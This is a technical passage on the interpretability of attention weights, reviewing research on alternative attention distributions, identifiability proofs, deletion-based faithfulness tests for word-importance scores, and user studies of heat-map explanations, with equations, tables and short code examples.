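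A good score on this test shows that the weights are informative about the answer, but not that the highlighted words led the recurrent network to it. The recurrent network processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so the weights can encode its answer. If it put most of its weight on "the" in negative reviews and on "a" in positive ones, the small network could learn this pattern and score well, although neither word describes the film.

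### Training a whole model to have different weights

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter met their own objection by training complete networks to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. The training minimised

$$\text{difference in predictions}-\lambda\times\text{difference in weights}$$

so a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Here are some of the results:

| Task | λ | F1 | Average change in prediction | JSD from original weights |
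|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |

On film reviews, a complete network predicted as accurately as the original even though its attention weights differed from the original's by a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum. On diabetes, accuracy fell once the weights differed that much. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can be manipulated, but that searching separately for each text had made this look much easier than it is.

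The last row of the previous table also comes from the networks with λ = 0.001. The diabetes network was already worse than the original, which partly explains its low score of 0.503. The film-review network was as accurate as the original, yet the small network scored only 0.700 with its weights, well below the 0.863 for equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter count this against the alternative weights. A recurrent network can evidently classify reviews well while giving high weights to words that are little use on their own. Ordinary training produced better weights, but readers of heat maps can't infer this from high accuracy alone.

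The same manipulation works on transformers. Brunner and colleagues cite experiments by Pruthi and others, who trained self-attention models to produce different attention weights with very little loss of accuracy.

Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can go with the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with whole models. A prediction therefore doesn't establish which words the model weighted heavily. This doesn't make the original weights a false description of the original model, because a second network with other weights only shows another way to reach the prediction. In defending attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights contain useful information, but they conceded that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

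### Removing the most heavily weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test, asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, not which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their recurrent models first combined words into sentence vectors and then attended to those vectors, usually ten or fewer.

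Removing the sentence with the most weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But it left the predicted class unchanged in roughly 86 to 91 percent of texts. One reason is that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. In ten of those models, it needed fewer in more than half of the texts.

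The results depended heavily on how much the model mixed information between words before applying attention. Among models that attended directly to hundreds of words, those that first processed the whole text with a recurrent network often kept their decision until most of the attention weight had been removed. The decision changed much sooner when each vector drew only on close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Transformers mix words in every layer, so these results are a reason for caution about their later layers, although Serrano and Smith did not test transformers and looked only at the last attention layer.

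According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing low-attention tokens in these experiments sometimes caused catastrophic failures. The original results are milder, since only a few percent of texts changed class when a random sentence was removed but not when the highest-attention sentence was removed.

Chaszczewicz also reports an argument that the 2019 papers all concentrated on one type of task and that attention explains more in other types. Serrano and Smith tested only classification, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter, but Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and found low correlations there.

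### Why many rows of weights give one output

Brunner and colleagues showed that the problem also exists in transformers, and that for long texts it follows from the sizes of the vectors. Take a head whose value vectors have only one number each, and three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give

$$0.2\times1+0.6\times2+0.2\times3=2$$

The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) also give 0.45 + 0.20 + 1.35 = 2. The middle token has most of the weight in one row and the least in the other, but later parts of the model receive the same output from both.

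Every row of the form (0.2 + t, 0.6 − 2t, 0.2 + t) gives the same output, because adding t times (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes the output by t(1 − 4 + 3) = 0. The weights still sum to 1, and they stay between 0 and 1 for any t from −0.2 to 0.3, so infinitely many such rows exist.

In general, let a be the row of weights, n the number of tokens and T the table whose rows are the tokens' transformed vectors. The head's output is aT. Adding a change δ to the weights preserves the output and gives a valid row if

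$$\delta T=0,\qquad \sum_j\delta_j=0,\qquad a_j+\delta_j\ge0\ \text{ for every } j$$

Changes that satisfy δT = 0 form what mathematicians call the left null space of T. To find its size for a text of 128 tokens and a head size of 64, as in BERT, we can count unknowns and equations. The change has 128 unknown numbers. The output matrix turns each value vector into 768 numbers, but these are all combinations of the same 64, so keeping the output fixed takes at most 64 independent equations. At least 128 − 64 = 64 dimensions remain. Keeping the sum of the weights at one takes one more equation:

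$$128-64-1=63$$

The weights can still change along all of these dimensions without becoming negative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. The steps must be very small if some weights are close to zero, so a row with almost all its weight on one token may allow hardly any change.

With head size d, alternatives therefore exist whenever a row covers more than d + 1 tokens. In a GPT-style model, row i covers i tokens, so with a head size of 64 the weights are normally unique up to row 65 and not after it. For a row of 8,192 tokens and a head size of 128, the weights can vary in at least 8,063 dimensions. All the alternatives give exactly the same head output, and therefore exactly the same final answer. Jain and Wallace set the much weaker condition that the prediction stay nearly the same.

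### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row into a part inside the left null space and a part at right angles to it, and called the second part effective attention:

$$a_{\text{eff}}=a-\text{projection of } a \text{ onto the left null space of } T$$

In the example, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which also gives an output of 2. But its entries sum to 0.86, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as each token's share of the attention.

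For texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention in BERT was the same as ordinary attention. The correlation between them fell as texts grew towards 128 tokens. The separator token's large share of attention disappeared in effective attention, as did a peak on punctuation in the last layers. In one head, on a passage about "military brats" (the children of soldiers), the special tokens received less weight and a link between "make" and a distant "them" became visible. The object of "make" was a different "them" that referred to the same children. Brunner and colleagues present this as a single example that needs more research.

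In the small example, effective attention loses the head's preference for the middle token. Its entries are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, exactly like the values. Of all the sets of coefficients that reproduce the output, effective attention is the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it depends only on the output and the transformed vectors. The original weights are better for finding which tokens the query matched, because effective attention discards any information about the match that can't be recovered from the output.

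A low effective weight on the separator also doesn't show that the model could work without it, and neither does a near-zero gradient.

### Which alternatives a head can produce

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that a head can produce only some tables of weights. If each query and key has 64 numbers, the table of scores has at most 64 independent rows, however long the text. Brunner and colleagues' proof covers how the weights combine the values but doesn't account for this limit on how the head computes the weights.

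Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and took texts of 66 to 128 tokens. For each text, they built 1,000 alternative tables of attention weights that preserved the head's output. They then worked backwards through the softmax to find the scores each table would need. Every set of scores had more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of the tables.

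This shows that most mathematically possible alternatives are out of reach, but not that all are. The alternatives were made by changing every row randomly and independently, so they were very unlikely to meet the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that smaller keys make the weights closer to unique, and they agree that the weights can still have alternatives.

We can roughly estimate how much the attention weights could vary without changing the outputs by comparing the number of free values with the number of equations. If we keep the keys and values and change only one query, there are 64 numbers to choose and 64 equations to satisfy, which normally leaves no continuous range of alternatives. If all the queries and keys may change, a table of scores for 128 tokens with 64 independent rows has 64 × (2 × 128 − 64) = 12,288 free numbers. Keeping 128 outputs of 64 numbers each takes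 8,192 equations, so about 4,096 dimensions should remain. A head with different learned parameters could therefore produce the same outputs for this text with different attention weights, but the weights have far less room to change in the existing head.

Developers can also avoid the problem by changing the model's design. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried smaller keys, which did not hurt performance on their classification tasks. With a key size of 1, accuracy on film reviews was 88.4 percent, compared with 80.3 percent at the usual size of 64. They also enlarged the value vectors to 512 numbers, which in practice kept the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. These were small models trained from scratch, and harder tasks may need larger keys.

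### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, wanted a unique row of weights that people could still read as shares. Their method, efficient attention, removes only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. In the example, it turns both rows into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to one and gives an output of 2.

Naim and Asher claim to prove that efficient attention never contains negative weights. A small calculation shows that this is wrong. For the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), we have to remove the part that lies along (1, −2, 1):

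$$(0.98,0.01,0.01)-\frac{0.98-0.02+0.01}{6}\,(1,-2,1)\approx(0.82,0.33,-0.15)$$

The result sums to one and preserves the output of 1.03, but the third weight is negative. Efficient attention, like effective attention, is therefore not always a probability distribution.

Naim and Asher ran their experiments on the simpler kind of model from the 2019 dispute. The original and efficient weights gave almost identical predictions, as the algebra requires. Where the original weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternatives gave closely matching predictions, their efficient versions were also similar. Naim and Asher took this as evidence that efficient attention restores the link between weights and predictions. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion, that rows with the same attention output have the same efficient attention. Different outputs can still lead to the same prediction. If the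 final layer added two numbers, for example, outputs of (1, 1) and (2, 0) would give the same prediction but would generally have different efficient attention.

### One text compared with every text

Recent proofs show that a model's behaviour on all possible inputs determines much more about its attention weights than a single output does. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied stacks of attention layers with one head each and no causal mask, feed-forward parts or residual connections. Apart from special cases, two such networks that give the same output for every input must compute the same attention scores, and therefore the same attention weights. Their query and key matrices can differ, but only in ways that leave the scores unchanged.

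*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a related result for a single layer with several heads. Heads that compute scores differently can't cancel or replace one another on every input, even if they can on a particular one.

These results fit those of Brunner and colleagues. In the three-token example, two heads that both give 2 for this text would give different outputs for some other text. The networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original matched it approximately on film reviews and hospital records, which are a small part of all possible inputs.

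In practice, though, it is hard to infer weights from outputs. Konda calculated what order of derivative of a softmax network's output, taken at an all-zero input, is needed to detect the last layer's scores. One layer requires third derivatives, while two, three and four layers require derivatives of order 7, 19 and 55. In the exceptional case where one layer makes all the tokens' vectors identical, the scores in later layers have no effect and cannot be recovered.

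Combining the heads adds another source of ambiguity. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that this sum doesn't determine what each head contributed. If two heads add 3 and 1, the next layer receives the same 4 as if they had added 2 and 2. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by saving each head's output during the run.

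### What this means for the weights a model computed

A researcher with access to the model can also read the weights directly instead of inferring them from the output. The head computes them from the queries and keys before it mixes the values, and they are fixed for a given text and model. If the table contains (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the head used those weights, even though (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) would have given the same output.

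If a different row of attention weights would give the same output, then the output did not require this particular row. This also makes comparisons between heat maps less reliable, because two models, or two versions of one model, can have visibly different maps even when their heads produce the same outputs. A researcher should compare the heads' outputs as well before drawing a conclusion from a difference between maps.

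How much freedom there is depends on the text and the head, and it is possible to measure it for each token. A linear program can find the smallest and largest weight that a token could have with the same output:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog

n = len(weights)                             # one row of the attention table
A = np.vstack([T.T, np.ones(n)])             # T: one value vector per token
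b = np.append(weights @ T, 1.0)              # same output, sum of one
c = np.eye(n)[j]                             # the weight on token j
low = linprog(c, A_eq=A, b_eq=b).fun         # negative weights are excluded
high = -linprog(-c, A_eq=A, b_eq=b).fun
```

With values of 1, 2 and 3 and an output of 2, the middle token's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, so the output alone is no evidence that it had any. With an output of 2.9, the third token's weight has to be between 0.90 and 0.95. Different sets of weights could still give that output, but all of them put most of the weight on the third token. The true range may be narrower, because the program ignores the limit on which weights the queries and keys can produce.

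If a token's weight can vary only within a narrow range around a high value without changing the head's output, that output depends on a large weight on the token's vector. The model might still give the same answer without the head.

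## Testing an explanation by deleting words

If a list of word scores is right, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the model's answer much more than deleting the lowest-scoring ones. Anyone who can run the model can check this, whichever method produced the scores.

### The procedure

The tester ranks the words by score, deletes the top 10 percent and records the probability that the model still gives its original answer. The tester repeats this with larger shares, then deletes the same shares from the bottom of the ranking. The deletion gap is the difference between the average probability after deleting top words and the average after deleting bottom words. Deleting the top words measures comprehensiveness, and keeping only the top words measures sufficiency.

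Deleting any tenth of a text may lower the probability, so the test needs baselines. A random ranking, averaged over several draws, shows how much of the drop comes from deletion alone. A simple rule, such as deleting the rarest words first, is a harder baseline to beat.

Here are invented probabilities of "negative" for a ten-word film review. The model gives the full review 0.90.

| Share deleted | Top-scoring words | Bottom-scoring words | Random words | Rarest words |
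|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The method outperforms a word-frequency list by only 0.08, despite a deletion gap of 0.39. Deleting the top-scoring words lowers the probability by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.35 for the rarest words and 0.15 for random words. A proper test would average over hundreds of texts.

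For a GPT-style model, the test takes a few lines:

```python
def prob(hidden):                               # positions to hide
    mask = torch.ones_like(inputs["input_ids"])
    mask[0, hidden] = 0
    out = model(inputs["input_ids"], attention_mask=mask)
    return out.logits[0, -1].softmax(-1)[answer_id].item()

order = words[scores[words].argsort(descending=True)]
for share in (0.1, 0.2, 0.5):
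    k = max(1, int(share * len(order)))
    print(share, prob(order[:k]), prob(order[-k:]))
```

`words` holds the positions that the test may hide, which should exclude special tokens and the position that predicts the answer.

Published methods don't always beat a random deletion order. Huang and Chan deleted text in steps of 5 percent and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its predicted class. On two sets of film reviews, plain gradients and integrated gradients both did slightly worse than random order.

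### Damaged text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of an intervention and the model was trained on texts altered in the same way. Ordinary deletion tests fail the second condition because the model wasn't trained on texts with words deleted, which is the usual objection to these tests.

The code above hides a word by blocking all attention to it, as Lan and colleagues did. The other words keep their positions, and the tokenizer doesn't have to split the text again. Other tests cut the word out or replace it with a mask token. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages its results over all three methods. Reporting them separately would be more informative, since a ranking that scores best under only one method may do so because of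 how that method removes words.

Deleting words can also leave a fluent text with a different meaning. One negative review in Huang and Chan's data contains the phrase "very little positive". Without "little", the phrase becomes "very positive", and the model's answer may change because of the added praise as well as the lost criticism.

Deleting words damages the text even when they are chosen at random, so comparing against a random baseline corrects for some of this damage. The correction is incomplete because random deletion removes many articles and commas, while a good ranking removes mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, which probably does more damage.

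### Deleting a sink

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest attention weight in 98 percent of heads. A ranking by raw attention will therefore usually put the start token at the top. Barbero and colleagues found that deleting that token can severely damage the model's predictions, so raw attention would score extremely well on the deletion test without identifying any words that mattered.

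The usual remedy is to exempt such tokens from deletion. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) keeps Llama's start token, its turn markers and a line-break token in place and omits them from the scores. It still tests ordinary punctuation, which may contribute to the model's answer. But full stops can also be sinks, so it helps to run the test twice, once deleting punctuation and once keeping it. If a method's lead disappears when punctuation is kept, the lead probably came from disrupting the model by deleting sinks.

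### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Huang and Chan examined soft deletion, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to reduce the damage. It treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word's embedding, and replaces the embedding with zeros otherwise. Let D₀ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for an input of all zeros. The two measures are

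$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

D<sub>keep</sub> is the distance after keeping each word with probability equal to its score, and D<sub>remove</sub> is the distance after removing each word with that probability. Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness, and higher values are better for both.

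The flaw is that a method can do better by giving every word a higher score. Its Soft-NS rises because more of the text survives, and its Soft-NC rises because more of the text disappears. Huang and Chan show the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews:

| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
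| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores come second on Soft-NS, well ahead of methods that actually examine the model, because they keep 80 words.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan proposed a correction that makes every method keep the same expected number of words. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

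$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps about 1 word on average and the second keeps 1.6. With π = 0.4, α is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, so both end up with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The corrected test then treats them as the same explanation.

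Huang and Chan also introduced Grad-ELLM, a method for GPT-style models. For each token, it multiplies the value vector by a softened attention weight and by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the head output, then sums the products and sets negative totals to zero. The table gives the corrected measures, averaged over five datasets and all values of π.

| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NC, Mistral |
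|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
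| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on the corrected Soft-NS, but all except ReAGent are nearly tied. Grad-ELLM has the best average Soft-NC for both models. For Mistral, the averages range only from 0.490 to 0.520, with random scores in the middle.

For Llama, Grad-ELLM's lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Soft-NC values are several times higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), last-layer attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). Huang and Chan also tried several layer counts for Grad-ELLM on each dataset and model, and kept the one that did best on these same measures. The correction is a clear improvement, but the evidence for Grad-ELLM is weak.

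### Tests that disagree

On Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test, Value Zeroing did best for Llama and last-layer attention did best for Mistral. On the corrected Soft-NC for Llama, both methods averaged slightly below random scores. Which method performs best can therefore depend on the test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For a made-up case, take a review that calls a film "hardly good, dull and tedious", with a probability of 0.90 for "negative":

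| Word marked as important | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| dull | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Hardly" has the best comprehensiveness score (higher is better), and "dull" has the best sufficiency score (lower is better). Both results are valid. The model needs "hardly" to interpret "good". "Dull" alone is enough for a negative prediction, but deleting it has less effect because a near-synonym remains beside it.

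Shanklin and colleagues showed that both measures can also disagree with infidelity, which checks the size of the scores as well as their order. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output predicted from the scores when the text is altered and the actual change. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which test to use. For example, someone who wants to know which words to remove from a prompt to change the answer should care more about comprehensiveness.

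### A planted fact in a long prompt

A different kind of test uses a prompt for which the tester knows the relevant words in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. They first made sure that the model answered correctly. They then measured what share of each method's total score fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. Here are the results for Mistral 7B, in percent:

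| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient size | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| TDD (uses next-token predictions) | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, the six existing methods put 94 to 99 percent of their total score on irrelevant text. In a heat map from AT2, much of that score was on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

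Much of what Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse comes from the number of irrelevant tokens. Only about 72 tokens are relevant in either the 1,000-token or the 10,000-token prompt, so in the longer one, tiny scores on nearly 10,000 other tokens add up to a large total. AT2 gives the relevant tokens 2.8 times the share they would get from equal scoring at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000, so by this measure it separates them better in the longer prompt.

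A second experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3 14B questions about what was left. With AT2's scores, accuracy was 82.1 percent after removing a tenth of the tokens, 81.2 percent after removing half and 56.0 percent after removing nine tenths. With equal scores for every token, accuracy after the same removals was 59.0, 45.5 and 3.6 percent. The rankings are useful even though the totals are misleading, so for a long prompt it is safer to show only the highest-scoring passages than to say what percentage of the answer came from each part.

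Zhang and colleagues' own method, ABO, adds an adjustable number to the attention scores of each token in every head and layer. It searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty for raising many tokens at once, and uses those numbers as the word scores. ABO did best in both experiments, though it still put about 85 percent of its score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. It needs a separate search for every text, and its results vary between runs. Because ABO measures which tokens could push the model towards the answer if they received more attention, a high score doesn't prove that the model relied on that token in the original run.

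### Highly weighted words that oppose the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that opposes it. Liu and colleagues measured how often this misleads. For each text, they took the word x* with the largest explanation weight w (ignoring its sign), replaced it, and calculated the change in the probability of the predicted class:

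$$\Delta C=f(x)-f(x\setminus x^*)$$

If w is positive, ΔC should be positive too, because deleting a supporting word should make the model less confident. Liu and colleagues counted a violation whenever w and ΔC had opposite signs. With raw attention, a violation was any case where the model became more confident without its most heavily weighted word.

| Explanation | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
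|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The top word by attention opposed the prediction in roughly a third of cases. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so attention carries some information about direction. Multiplying attention by the gradient nearly solves the problem. Multiplying by only the gradient's size also helps, although it adds no sign, because it changes which word ranks first.

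The usual deletion tests miss these errors. Liu and colleagues found that texts with and without a violation had almost the same sufficiency scores, because the tests remove many words at once and one wrong sign has little effect on the total.

The text models in this experiment were recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, and only the image-question models included transformers. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which suggests that large language models may do worse, though the experiment didn't test them. The test also counts a rise from 0.990 to 0.991 as a violation, so some of the violations may be trivial.

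### Why one score per word cannot be enough

Anyone who reads word scores as contributions assumes that they add up, so that removing two words should change the output by the sum of their scores. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025, proved that a transformer can't behave this way in general. An additive model has the form

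$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(t_i)$$

The proof considers a text that repeats one word. If "perfect" has a score of 1.5, an additive model's output must rise by 1.5 each time the word appears again. In a transformer, every copy has the same value vector v, and the attention weights sum to one. The head's output for n copies is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v=v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i=v$$

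This is the same for one copy as for a hundred. The later parts of the layer therefore get the same input and give the same output, as do all the layers above. The output can't rise by 1.5 per copy, so the transformer isn't additive. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

The proof leaves out position information, which real models have and could in principle use to count the copies. They could also count using a special token at the start of every text, because its share of the attention falls as words are added. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of a reasonable size can't use position information well enough, and their experiments support this. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. The models gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, whereas simple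 networks without attention learned the rule fairly well.

Averaging also means that a word's effect depends on the other words in the text. Suppose a model gives equal attention to every word, and "superb", "fine" and "awful" alone would produce outputs of 3, 1 and −3. Adding "fine" to "superb" lowers the output from 3 to 2, while adding it to "awful" raises the output from −3 to −1, so no single number describes what "fine" contributes. A score can still be correct for one word in one text, but a list of such scores can't reliably predict the output after several deletions.

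Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two scores, a value v and an importance s, in a model called SLALOM:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

SLALOM is a single attention step in which each word's value is one number. In a film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would suggest a positive review by itself but hardly matter beside other words. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and predicted the new output, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 percent lower than that of the next best method, relevance propagation.

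Single scores did much better when only the order of the words mattered. In a test that added the highest-ranked words to an empty text one at a time, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did as well as SLALOM. One score per word can therefore be good enough for choosing which words to highlight, but a ranking test is not enough to support a statement such as "this word accounts for 30 percent of the answer".

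### Whether highlighting helps people

Deletion tests measure faithfulness, but a faithful heat map may still be of little use to the person reading it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 psychology participants among nine groups. All of them saw pictures of birds and an image classifier's predictions. One group saw nothing else, five also saw heat maps from different methods, and three also saw other kinds of explanation, such as which concepts mattered or what change to the picture would have changed the prediction.

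Participants then predicted which pictures the model would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu measured trust as the share of correct classifications that people expected to be correct, and mistrust as the share of errors that they expected to be errors. They combined the two into a measure of reliance. None of the three measures differed significantly between the heat-map groups and the group without explanations, while explanations based on concepts or on changes to the picture did significantly better. Heat maps also didn't help people tell more reliable networks from less reliable ones.

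The title is broader than the experiment supports. The heat maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, applied to a convolutional network, so participants never saw a transformer's attention weights. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a transformer called XLNet. The interface highlighted words by their attention weight in the last layer, averaged over heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average ratings of the highlighted words ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6, depending on the type of study and the style of highlighting. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

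Coloured backgrounds were more popular with the experts than bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely. The experts reported less mental effort with coloured backgrounds than with plain text, but felt they performed better with plain text. Five people are too few for firm conclusions. Averaging the last layer's heads is also one of the least informative ways to display attention, so the low ratings may reflect that choice as much as attention itself.

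Adding written explanations can make such displays more convincing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw visual explanations of a model's predictions with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of how well they understood the model by 0.47 standard deviations and their trust in it by 0.39, and the two increases went together. These are self-ratings, so they don't show whether the readers got better at predicting when the model would be wrong.
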